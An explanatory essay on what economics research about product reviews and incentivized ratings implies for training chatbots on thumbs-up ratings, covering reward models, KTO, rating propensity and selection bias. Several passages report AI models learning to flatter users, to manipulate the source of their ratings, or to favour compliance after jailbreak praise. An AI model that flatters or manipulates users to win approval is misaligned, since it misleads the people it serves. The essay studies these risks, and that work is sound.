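# What research on incentivized product reviews teaches about training AI models on user ratings

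## How product reviews and chatbot ratings are collected and used

A product review is a buyer's judgement of something they bought, published for other shoppers to see, usually with a score from one to five stars. AI companies collect similar judgements from users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models. Users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the ratings they leave in ordinary use are called thumbs data. Some companies train their models on this data so that later versions give more answers like the ones users approved of.

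Economists and marketing researchers have studied product reviews for about two decades, and much of their work concerns how reviews mislead. They distinguish between organic reviews, which customers write without a reward; solicited reviews, which someone asked for, with or without a reward; and incentivized reviews, which customers give in exchange for money, a discount or a free product. How far the findings about these reviews apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbots depends on how each system collects and uses ratings.

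### From a purchase to a star rating to later sales

According to Amazon's guide for shoppers, a customer writes a review by picking an order from their order history, choosing one to five stars, and adding a headline and some text. They can also attach photos or video. Most problems with reviews arise because reviewing is voluntary.

Amazon then combines the separate ratings into the single figure that shoppers see. In 2015, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*, the company switched from a plain average to a machine-learned formula that took account of a review's age, its helpful votes and whether the reviewer had bought the product on the site. Amazon still gives newer reviews more weight because products may get better or worse over time. A rating from someone without a verified purchase does not count until that person adds text,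 an image or a video, according to a help page that SEAmod quoted on Amazon's seller forum.

Two studies found that better reviews increase book sales. Good books tend to earn good ratings and also sell well, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that ratings affect sales. *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales* (Chevalier and Mayzlin, 2003) compared sales of books on Amazon and on Barnes & Noble's site. When a book's reviews improved on one site, its sales there rose relative to the other, and one-star reviews had more effect than five-star ones. *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2021) compared the effects of Amazon's star ratings and professional critics, using daily data on 21,546 editions across Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites, where the same book can have different ratings. It estimated that a 1 percent higher star rating increases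 sales by about 0.63 percent, so a book that moves from 4.0 to 4.4 stars would sell roughly 6 percent more. The effect is larger when a book has more ratings.

By one estimate, star ratings benefited book buyers more than ten times as much in total as professional reviews, mainly because nearly every book has star ratings and very few get a newspaper review. That wide coverage also makes errors in the ratings matter, because they lead people to the wrong book.

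### From a thumbs click to a changed model

When a ChatGPT user gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its policy in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers business customers, describes a similar rule. The company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID, and may train on it. If a ChatGPT user has opted out, OpenAI can therefore train only on the new conversations that the user chose to rate.

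Engineers then build a dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this. The team used a heart-shaped "Love" reaction instead of a thumb, but the method works for either button. Only about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages received a heart. The team assembled one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. They over-sampled examples with hearts so that these made up 10 percent of the set. If none of those 100,000 examples is a duplicate, collecting them would take roughly 100 million messages.

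With this dataset the engineers train a reward model, which is a model that predicts a rating or preference and whose score they then use to train the assistant. It is typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The team fits it with a loss function called binary cross-entropy, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, another paper from Meta, write in this form:

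$$L = -\left[\,s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(u(x,y))\bigr)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the answer, and $u(x,y)$ is the model's raw score. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts that score into a predicted probability of a click, and $s$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. If the user clicked and the model had predicted a 90 percent chance of a click, the loss is 0.11. If it had predicted 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss. For each kind of answer, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of such answers that users in the dataset clicked.

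If every unrated answer gets the label 0, the reward model's prediction mixes approval with rating propensity, the probability that an experience receives a rating at all. Suppose that 1 percent of users rate a careful explanation of a tax rule and 95 percent of those approve, while 2 percent rate a cheerful goodbye and 60 percent of those approve. The explanation gets a thumbs-up 0.95 percent of the time and the goodbye 1.2 percent of the time, so the reward model will learn to score the goodbye higher. A company can avoid this by training only on answers rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but then it learns nothing from the unrated ones.

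The assistant is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Han and colleagues had their model write four candidate answers at a time and ran on the order of 10,000 updates, in batches of 128. The reward model's prediction of what a user would have clicked replaces ratings from actual users at this stage.

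Approval is usually one score among several. In the simplest arrangement the engineers add the scores up with weights:

$$R = w_1 r_{\text{helpful}} + w_2 r_{\text{safe}} + w_3 r_{\text{approval}}$$

Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts, with a separate set of prompts for each of the three scores. The choice of weights can determine which answer wins. In an invented example with just two scores, a blunt correction gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for approval, while a soothing but vaguer answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and approval 0.1, the correction wins by 0.83 to 0.69. With the same ratings, the soothing answer wins once the weight on approval rises above one third, and at 0.5 it wins by 1.05 to 0.95. OpenAI made a change of this general kind in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up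 and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

There is also a route that skips the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers with the label "good" or "bad". The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against some reference point. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the method computes

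$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much likelier the model in training ($\pi_\theta$) is to write that answer than the model it started from ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$). The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from its starting version on the whole. A good answer contributes $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ and a bad one $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$, and training pushes the total up. Good answers therefore have to become more likely by more than the general drift, and bad ones have to fall below it. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens.

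The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for lopsided counts, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good ones 10 to 15 times as heavily. Their method still outperformed DPO, a popular method that needs answers in pairs, after they discarded 90 percent of the good examples in one dataset. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a label that strongly contradicts what the model already does has almost no effect on training. This protects against mis-clicks, but it can also suppress a rare correct rating. When raters disagree, the method with its default settings moves towards the majority, even if most raters are making the same mistake. The team created the test data by splitting existing comparisons into single labels, so the tests show that the method can work without pairs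 but provide little evidence of how it performs on ratings from a live product.

### Thumbs data and comparisons by paid annotators

The usual alternative to thumbs data is to pay people. An annotator reads a conversation, sees two possible answers to the same message, and picks the better one. The reward model then trains on a different loss, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ now stands for the reward model's score:

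$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

Both answers follow the same conversation $x$, so the subtraction cancels whatever depends on the conversation alone (the topic, the user's mood, how the chat had gone up to then). These effects remain in thumbs data. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could lower its loss by recognising the topic without judging the answer.

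Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single rated answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, deleted one answer at random from every pair, labelled the other good or bad, and trained a reward model on the remaining answers. It was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the answer annotators preferred than a model trained on the intact pairs, and the gap shrank as the number of examples grew. The result is encouraging but limited, because the labels still came from annotators and the answers were kept at random, whereas users of a real product decide which answers get a rating.

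A company that pays annotators chooses which conversations they rate and gets a label for every item it sends out. It can also screen the comparisons. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs by differences in length and number of emoji to keep the reward model from relying too heavily on either. Paid annotators can still disagree, however. In one of the experiments, three annotators judged each pair. Trained reward models matched their verdict about 71 to 73 percent of the time on pairs where all three agreed, but only about 60 percent of the time when tested against one annotator's choice, picked at random. Untrained models managed about 67 and 59 percent, respectively.

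Annotators also follow guidelines that researchers wrote and work on other people's problems, while a user with a broken spreadsheet knows whether the advice fixed it. This is a serious argument for using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Han and colleagues make it at length. Another argument is that user feedback costs the company nothing, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

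### Selection bias and measurement bias

Product reviews and chatbot ratings can both contain two kinds of error. Selection bias occurs when the people who leave ratings, or the experiences they rate, differ from the rest. A restaurant that leaves comment cards by the door will hear mostly from diners who enjoyed themselves enough to linger. Measurement bias occurs when a rating reflects something other than the quality it is meant to measure. If the waiter stands at the table while a diner fills in the card, the diner may add a star out of politeness.

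Write $q$ for the true quality of an experience and $y$ for the rating it would receive. The gap between the average rating on display and the average quality of all experiences then splits exactly into two parts:

$$E[y \mid \text{rated}] - E[q] = \underbrace{E[q \mid \text{rated}] - E[q]}_{\text{selection bias}} + \underbrace{E[y - q \mid \text{rated}]}_{\text{measurement bias}}$$

Suppose the restaurant's diners enjoyed their meals at an average of 3.5 out of 5, those who filled in cards enjoyed theirs at 4.2, and politeness in front of the waiter added 0.4 to every card. The cards would average 4.6. If the owner got every diner to fill one in, the average would fall to 3.9, which is still 0.4 too high because of politeness. If the owner instead sent the waiter away and left the cards by the door, the average would be 4.2, which is 0.7 too high. The two biases can also offset each other.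 If only annoyed diners filled in cards, politeness might make the average about right, and removing either bias alone would make it less accurate.

Selection and measurement problems both appear in Meta's data. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the selection of rated conversations led the reward model to learn mostly from those uses. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to an assistant that has just turned them down, even for a good reason. Collecting ratings from more people would not fix this measurement problem.

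For training, the size of a bias in ratings matters less than whether it varies from one answer to another. If politeness raised every answer's rating by the same amount, the ranking would not change, and the model would learn the same things. If only flattering answers get higher ratings, the ranking changes and the model learns to flatter.

### Where the comparison with reviews breaks down

Product reviews are public, and readers can decide how much weight to give each one. A shopper on Amazon can sort by date, read only the one-star reviews, or filter for verified purchases. Chevalier and Mayzlin found signs in their data on review length that customers read the text and do not rely on the summary figures alone. A shopper who only wants to know about a book can ignore a review that says "arrived late, one star." A chatbot user's thumbs-down goes to an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts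 the model to raise its score. If the user gave that rating because they were having a bad day, the optimizer does not correct for it unless an engineer has built in a way to do so.

Product reviews also benefit from having many ratings for the same item. The average edition in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample had 984 ratings on Amazon's American site by the end of 2018, so one reader's unusual taste barely affected the average rating. An AI assistant writes most of its answers for one person, who may not rate them. The reward model is therefore trained on pooled ratings of different answers to different questions. It learns what the highly rated answers have in common, which may be tone as easily as accuracy.

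The larger difference is in how ratings change the product. A book's text stays the same however many reviews it gets. Other products do change, and sellers have tried to influence their ratings, which is why Amazon banned reviews in exchange for free products in 2016. But a seller changes a product slowly and by guesswork, whereas a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes it automatically, in thousands of small steps, each meant to raise the predicted rating. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study the full cycle, in which a company releases a model, collects ratings, retrains the model with KTO, then releases the result and collects ratings again. They argue that any system trained to maximise a score is under pressure to influence the source of that score by whatever means work.

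A small bias in user ratings can grow when the ratings are used to train a chatbot. If users rate answers slightly too highly when those answers compliment them, the next version of the chatbot compliments users more, and the next batch of ratings comes from conversations with that version. A similar bias in book reviews is fairly harmless, because slightly overrating books with attractive covers only makes them sell slightly more copies than they should.

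## Who chooses to rate, and who stays silent

Most buyers never write a review, and most chatbot answers never get a rating. At Meta, only about one message in a thousand received a heart. Having so few ratings would do little harm if raters were a random sample of all users. In product markets they are not, partly because of who buys a product and partly because of which buyers think their experience is worth reporting.

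### Why product reviews form a J

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. The average was about four stars in each category, and between 72 and 78 percent of reviews gave four or five. A bar chart of the ratings looks roughly like the letter J, with a tall peak at five stars, a small one at one star, and a dip in between. The shape also appeared in products with more than 2,000 reviews, so small samples don't explain it. It even appeared in products that averaged three stars, where many reviewers thought the product was excellent, others thought it was terrible, and few thought it was average.

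Hu and colleagues attribute the J-shaped distribution of ratings to two kinds of self-selection. Acquisition bias, which they call purchasing bias, arises because people mostly buy things they already expect to like. Someone who hates horror films doesn't buy them, and so never gives them one star. Underreporting bias arises because buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to make the effort to write a review than buyers who want to brag or complain.

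Suppose 10,000 people would give a novel three stars on average if they all read it.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's opinion | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| Share who buy | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | |
| Buyers' opinion | 200 | 600 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 | 3.41 |
| Share of buyers who post | 20% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 20% | |
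| Posted reviews | 40 | 24 | 16 | 48 | 160 | 3.92 |

Acquisition bias raises the average rating from 3.00 to 3.41, and underreporting raises it again to 3.92. Delighted and angry buyers are equally likely to post in this example, but underreporting still raises the average because there are four times as many delighted buyers as angry ones. If everyone had bought the book, the same posting habits would have produced two equal peaks and left the average at 3.00.

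Hu and colleagues tested their explanation with an experiment in which every participant reviewed the same randomly chosen product. Their ratings were roughly normally distributed, with about as many positive reviews as negative ones. The product's ratings on Amazon formed a J-shaped curve and had a significantly higher average. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that people's tastes are polarized. But the participants chose neither the product nor whether to review it, so the experiment removed both biases at once and can't show how much each contributes.

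The pattern extends beyond Amazon. According to Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive*, three marketing researchers analysed over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that many were extreme and most were positive.

The tendency to post mainly extreme ratings seems to weaken as people get used to reviewing. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) found that hotel guests were more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, but less so if they were familiar with posting. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) found a similar pattern on Yelp. Most users with fewer than five ratings had an average of five stars, and another large group averaged one star. Among users with more ratings, the peak was at four. Part of that difference is arithmetic, though, because a person who has posted a single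 five-star rating has an average of five, and averages over many ratings are rarely so extreme.

### What silence meant on eBay

In the early 2000s, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and about 99 percent of the ratings were positive. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied trades in which one or both sides left no rating to estimate how many buyers were really satisfied. They used data from 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002. Buyers left a rating in 68 percent of the auctions, and neither side left one in 6,026.

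The method works because each trade has two witnesses. Suppose for now that traders either tell the truth or say nothing, and that each side decides independently whether to post. Both sides posted a positive rating in 28,916 auctions, only the buyer did in 5,318, and only the seller did in 10,220. When a satisfied buyer posted, then, there were 5,318 silent sellers for every 28,916 who posted a positive rating. If sellers behaved the same way when the buyer was silent, the number of auctions in which two satisfied traders both stayed silent would be at most

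$$10{,}220 \times \frac{5{,}318}{28{,}916} \approx 1{,}880$$

The actual number of silent auctions was more than three times as high. On these assumptions, most of them must have disappointed at least one side.

Dellarocas and Wood applied this reasoning to every combination of positive, neutral, negative and silent. With a simpler model, they estimated that 81.5 percent of buyers were satisfied. That model assumed that buyers and sellers rated independently, but eBay traders often answered a positive rating with one of their own. Satisfied pairs can therefore both post or both stay silent more often than the model predicts, which leads it to count some of their silence as dissatisfaction. To correct for this, Dellarocas and Wood built a fuller model that used the dates of the ratings to estimate how each side reacted to the other. They then estimated that 78.9 percent of buyers were satisfied,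 20.4 percent were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 percent were very dissatisfied.

Buyers' likelihood of leaving a rating varied widely with their satisfaction. When the seller had not yet posted a rating, about 68 percent of satisfied buyers left one, compared with under 3 percent of mildly dissatisfied buyers. The estimate for very dissatisfied buyers was 79 percent, but there were so few of them that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 52 to 97 percent. A positive rating from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers posted and cut the rate for mildly dissatisfied buyers by almost two thirds.

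These estimates assume that posted ratings were truthful. If some mildly disappointed buyers left polite positive ratings, the true satisfaction rate was lower still. *The Platform Matters*, which compared people's survey answers with the reviews they posted, found this pattern on TripAdvisor, where users posted more positive ratings than their negative survey answers would suggest. Some evidence from eBay also doesn't rely on a model of who stays silent. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), only 0.39 percent of the 44 million transactions completed in the United States in October 2011 led to negative feedback, although 1 percent led to a formal dispute.

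An eBay buyer might keep quiet for fear that the seller would retaliate with a negative rating, but a chatbot user has no such worry. Mildly disappointed users may still stay silent because clicking a button takes effort and brings them nothing. eBay's shoppers could not see how many of a seller's trades had gone unrated, and Dellarocas and Wood recommended publishing that number. A company that runs a chatbot already knows how many of its answers received no rating. But only the user can rate each conversation, so the company cannot use Dellarocas and Wood's method, which relied on ratings from both traders, to work out what the silent users thought.

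### Learning from reviews by people who chose to buy

Biased ratings can still be useful to a reader who understands the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, modeled how buyers learn about sellers and fitted the model to eBay's records. They estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could tell a good seller from a bad one more than 95 percent of the time, despite the bias in the ratings.

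Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, worked out mathematically when this kind of learning succeeds. In their model, a customer's satisfaction with a purchase is

$$u = \theta + \zeta + Q - p$$

where $Q$ is the product's quality (1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad), $p$ is the price, $\theta$ is the part of the customer's taste that they know before buying, and $\zeta$ is the part they discover afterwards. Shoppers look at the existing reviews, form a belief $q$ about the probability that the product is good, and buy it if they expect to be satisfied.

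The simplest case sets $p$ and $\zeta$ to zero, spreads $\theta$ evenly between −1 and 1, and has customers post a positive review whenever $u$ is at least zero. If everyone believes a bad product is good, nearly everyone buys it and half of the reviews are positive. If everyone believes it is bad, only people with a positive $\theta$ buy it, and they all like it, so every review is positive. Between these extremes, the positive share is $1/(1+q)$, or two thirds when shoppers think the product is equally likely to be good or bad. The product's reviews therefore improve as its reputation worsens.

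In this example, a good product gets only positive reviews, whatever people believed about it. When shoppers expect the worst, good and bad products therefore get identical reviews. To interpret a perfect score, a reader needs to know who was buying at the time.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that shoppers can correct for who chose to buy a product if they see the full history of purchases and reviews in order, and if some people keep buying even when the product's reputation is poor. Shoppers can then work out what each earlier customer believed and what sort of person would have bought the product, and discount the review accordingly. Their beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. Learning is harder when the site publishes only summary figures, such as the share of positive reviews. It is guaranteed if the scores a bad product could receive, across all possible beliefs, do not overlap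 with those a good one could receive. Information about earlier customers' tastes never slows learning and can speed it up.

This theory assumes ideally rational shoppers, and few real shoppers reason this way. Its main lesson for chatbots is that a reward model would need information about which users have stopped asking about a topic. Users who decide that a chatbot is unreliable on tax law will stop asking it about tax law, so the ratings of its tax answers will come increasingly from people who trust it. If an update made those answers worse and drove the doubters away, the approval rate could go up. A reward model that uses only the conversation and the answer can't correct for this, even if the company's logs contain some of the information needed.

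### How truthful ratings can favour the worse answer

Users may be more likely to rate some kinds of answer than others, and that difference alone can reverse their ranking. In an example with invented numbers, an accurate style of answering and an agreeable one each get 10,000 conversations. Every user who rates does so truthfully, clicking thumbs-up if satisfied and thumbs-down if dissatisfied.

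| | Accurate style | Agreeable style |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Share of satisfied users who rate | 1% | 2% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who rate | 3% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 130 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 35 |
| Positive share of ratings | 57% | 79% |

The accurate style satisfies 80 percent of its users and the agreeable style 65 percent, yet the agreeable style gets much better ratings. It still scores higher if the company counts every unrated answer as a zero, because it gets a thumbs-up in 1.3 percent of conversations, compared with 0.8 percent for the accurate style. Collecting a thousand times as many conversations would leave these percentages the same and make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

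The reversal is easiest to understand in terms of odds. If $a$ is the share of users who are satisfied, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the rating propensities of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

The accurate style's true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1, and its users' propensities to rate multiply those odds by one third. The agreeable style's true odds are about 1.86 to 1, and its users' propensities double them. If they had the same propensities as users of the accurate style, the agreeable style's positive share would be 38 percent and it would lose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) state a similar rule for review prompts in *Ask More, Hear Less*. If a prompt multiplies every product's odds of a positive review by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, but different multipliers can reorder the products.

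The agreeable style wins here once its multiplier is about 2.2 times that of the accurate style, and in the table it is six times as large. If the gap in true satisfaction were smaller, a smaller difference in propensities would reverse it. A friendly answer plausibly makes satisfied users more likely to rate and dissatisfied users less likely to, but this example is not evidence that it does. A company that knew all four propensities could correct the totals by giving more weight to experiences that users seldom rate, a method known as propensity weighting. It can easily count how many answers of each style received a rating, but to calculate the propensities it would also need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied.

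### What chatbot users write after an answer

Users also react to answers in what they type next, and researchers can study these reactions in public conversation logs. Such reactions are implicit feedback, meaning approval or disapproval inferred from a user's words or behaviour instead of from a rating button. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. About 82 percent of the messages contained no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

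Complaints outnumbered praise by about 17 to 1, whereas on eBay positive ratings outnumbered negative ones by well over 100 to 1. A likely reason is that a chatbot user who writes "that's the wrong year" may get a corrected answer, while one who writes "thanks" gets nothing more. On eBay, a complaint could bring retaliation and praise could bring praise in return. Thumbs data may differ from both, because a thumbs-down does not by itself fix the answer. Whether silent users tend to be unhappy or contented depends on what people gain or lose by speaking up.

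The counts also depend on what researchers count as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection called LMSYS, and labelled every user message after the first. They found feedback in most of WildChat's follow-ups, nearly all of it negative. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the 82 percent figure. Someone who asks for more detail may be unhappy with the answer or may just be curious.

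Liu and colleagues then looked at which requests led to praise. They used GPT-4o-mini to label a larger set of conversations. From each collection, they drew 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random, and scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The team read some of these conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for complying with an improper request.

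The two collections differed in the quality of the requests, which the team scored on criteria such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average score, perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a hard question. In LMSYS they had the lowest, at 0.18 compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many of these LMSYS requests were jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage the model. LMSYS comes from a site where people test and compare models, so it probably attracts more jailbreak attempts than an ordinary product would.

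Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own reading and found that only 26 percent of the messages it had marked as praise were praise. Such errors could hide a larger difference in toxicity or create a small one, so the jailbreaks the team found by reading are stronger evidence than the averages. Those jailbreaks show that some praise comes from people a company would not want to please.

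The team also tested whether this feedback could improve two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method was KTO, with praised answers labelled good and criticised ones bad. The others had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the small models to imitate, either to random requests or to requests whose original answers had drawn negative feedback. In one version, GPT-4o-mini also saw what the user had complained about. The team scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

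| Training method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

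KTO helped Mistral, which started from a very low score, but barely changed Vicuna on the short questions and made it slightly worse on the hard ones. Using the content of the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did much worse than ignoring the feedback and imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. The experiments used small models and imperfect labels, and cleaner data might give better results.

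Peng and colleagues got better results after heavy filtering. They threw out the neutral messages they could not reclassify, kept about 186,000 examples, and trained two reward models on them. The larger one beat eight conventional reward models on a hard test of whether a model scores correct answers above merely well-presented ones. It got 69.7 percent, and the best of the others got 62.8. On another standard test, RewardBench, it scored lower than seven of the eight. It was also built on a newer base model than the others, which may account for some of its success.

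The filtering made a large difference in one area, refusals. Users often complained when the chatbot correctly refused a request, and Peng and colleagues found and relabelled 572 such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the data. Without this correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90 to 29 percent on requests that a chatbot should refuse and rose from 72 to 97 percent on harmless requests that it should answer. The uncorrected complaints had trained the model to prefer compliance almost regardless of the request.

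Peng and colleagues also built pairs of datasets of equal size, one of which drew on ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on feedback from more users consistently did better. A company with a few very active raters may therefore learn less from them than the number of ratings suggests. However, the comparison included only users whose messages counted as feedback, so it does not show how the silent ones would have changed the result.

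## Free products for reviews on Amazon, and the 2016 ban

Customers usually decide for themselves whether to review what they have bought. Until October 2016, sellers on Amazon could also offer people free or discounted products in exchange for reviews. Amazon then banned this practice and gradually deleted the incentivized reviews already posted, so researchers could compare the same products with and without them.

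### How sellers recruited reviewers

According to Amazon's *Update on customer reviews*, the company had always prohibited payment for reviews, except that a reviewer could accept a free or discounted product if the review disclosed it. *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well* (Park, Aziz and Lee, 2022) reproduces a typical disclosure, in which the reviewer received the product "in exchange for my honest and unbiased review". Amazon argued that such reviews could help shoppers judge new products. Products without reviews are hard to sell and therefore struggle to get reviews, which economists call the cold-start problem.

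Active reviewers interviewed for *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2023) said that sellers approached people whose earlier incentivized reviews suggested they would write positive and informative ones. Reviewers who wanted more free products therefore had a reason to write positive reviews. Some were semi-professional and wrote hundreds of reviews, according to the University of Florida's *Incentivized online reviews inflate product ratings, sales, even when disclosed*.

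Incentivized reviews were rare across Amazon but common for some products. Park, Aziz and Lee trained a language model to recognise disclosures and found them in 7,082 of about 2.37 million reviews from just before the ban, or 0.3 percent. That share may be too low, because their dataset runs to October 2018, and by then Amazon had spent two years deleting incentivized reviews. Park, Shin and Xie deliberately chose products that had been offered in exchange for reviews, and found that 37 percent of those products' reviews disclosed an incentive.

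Amazon announced the ban on October 3, 2016. It exempted books, because publishers have long sent out advance copies, and its own program, Amazon Vine, in which Amazon invites the reviewers. It extended the ban to its British site on November 22. Amazon took much longer to delete the old reviews. In March 2017, 35 percent of the disclosed incentivized reviews that Park, Shin and Xie had collected were still on the site, and all were gone by December 2018.

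### Higher ratings despite disclosure

Requiring reviewers to disclose free products might have solved the problem by making reviewers take more care to be fair, or by making shoppers who read the disclosure trust the review less. Park, Shin and Xie tested both possibilities.

In September 2016, just before the ban, the researchers collected all 654,463 reviews of 5,273 products. Each product had at least one disclosed incentivized review by one of Amazon's 1,000 top-ranked reviewers. They searched the text for phrases such as "received a free sample" and found 241,831 incentivized reviews. They compared these with 310,580 reviews that had Amazon's verified-purchase tag and no disclosure.

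| Rating | Disclosed incentivized reviews | Verified reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.5% | 11.1% |
| 2 stars | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 stars | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| 4 stars | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| 5 stars | 78.6% | 60.7% |
| Average | 4.73 | 4.08 |

The incentivized reviews averaged 0.65 stars more, but sellers might simply have given away better products. To rule this out, the team fitted a regression:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha D_{ij} + \beta X_{ij} + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

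The variable $D_{ij}$ is 1 if review $j$ of product $i$ disclosed an incentive and 0 if it was a verified review. Each product has its own baseline $\gamma_i$, so $\alpha$ measures the rating gap between the two kinds of review for the same product. The controls $X_{ij}$ include the reviewer's rank and number of reviews, and how early the review appeared in the product's history. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.48 stars. The gap between incentivized and organic reviews may have been larger, since some verified reviewers had probably received something from the seller without disclosing it.

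This is strong evidence of rating inflation, a rise in ratings without a matching rise in quality, but it doesn't show that free products made anyone more generous. Sellers may have picked reviewers who were already generous. The team therefore looked at 620 top-ranked reviewers who had written both incentivized and verified reviews, and compared each person's ratings across the two kinds. The gap shrank to 0.17 stars.

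The drop from 0.48 to 0.17 suggests that the ratings had both selection bias and measurement bias. Choosing generous reviewers causes selection bias, and reviewers rating free products more kindly than purchased ones causes measurement bias. But 0.17 isn't a precise estimate of the measurement bias, because it comes from a small group of unusually active reviewers, and the products they received free were different from the ones they bought.

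Inflation was also greater for worse products. For this test the team used quality scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products in its own laboratories, for 105 appliances and electronic devices that had both kinds of review. The estimated inflation was

$$0.486 - 0.367\,Q$$

where $Q$ is the product's quality rank within its category, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Incentivized reviews therefore added about 0.49 stars to the worst product, 0.30 to a middling one and 0.12 to the best. Part of this pattern may come from the five-star ceiling, since a product that already averages 4.8 has little room to rise. Whatever the cause, incentivized reviews made good and bad products harder to tell apart.

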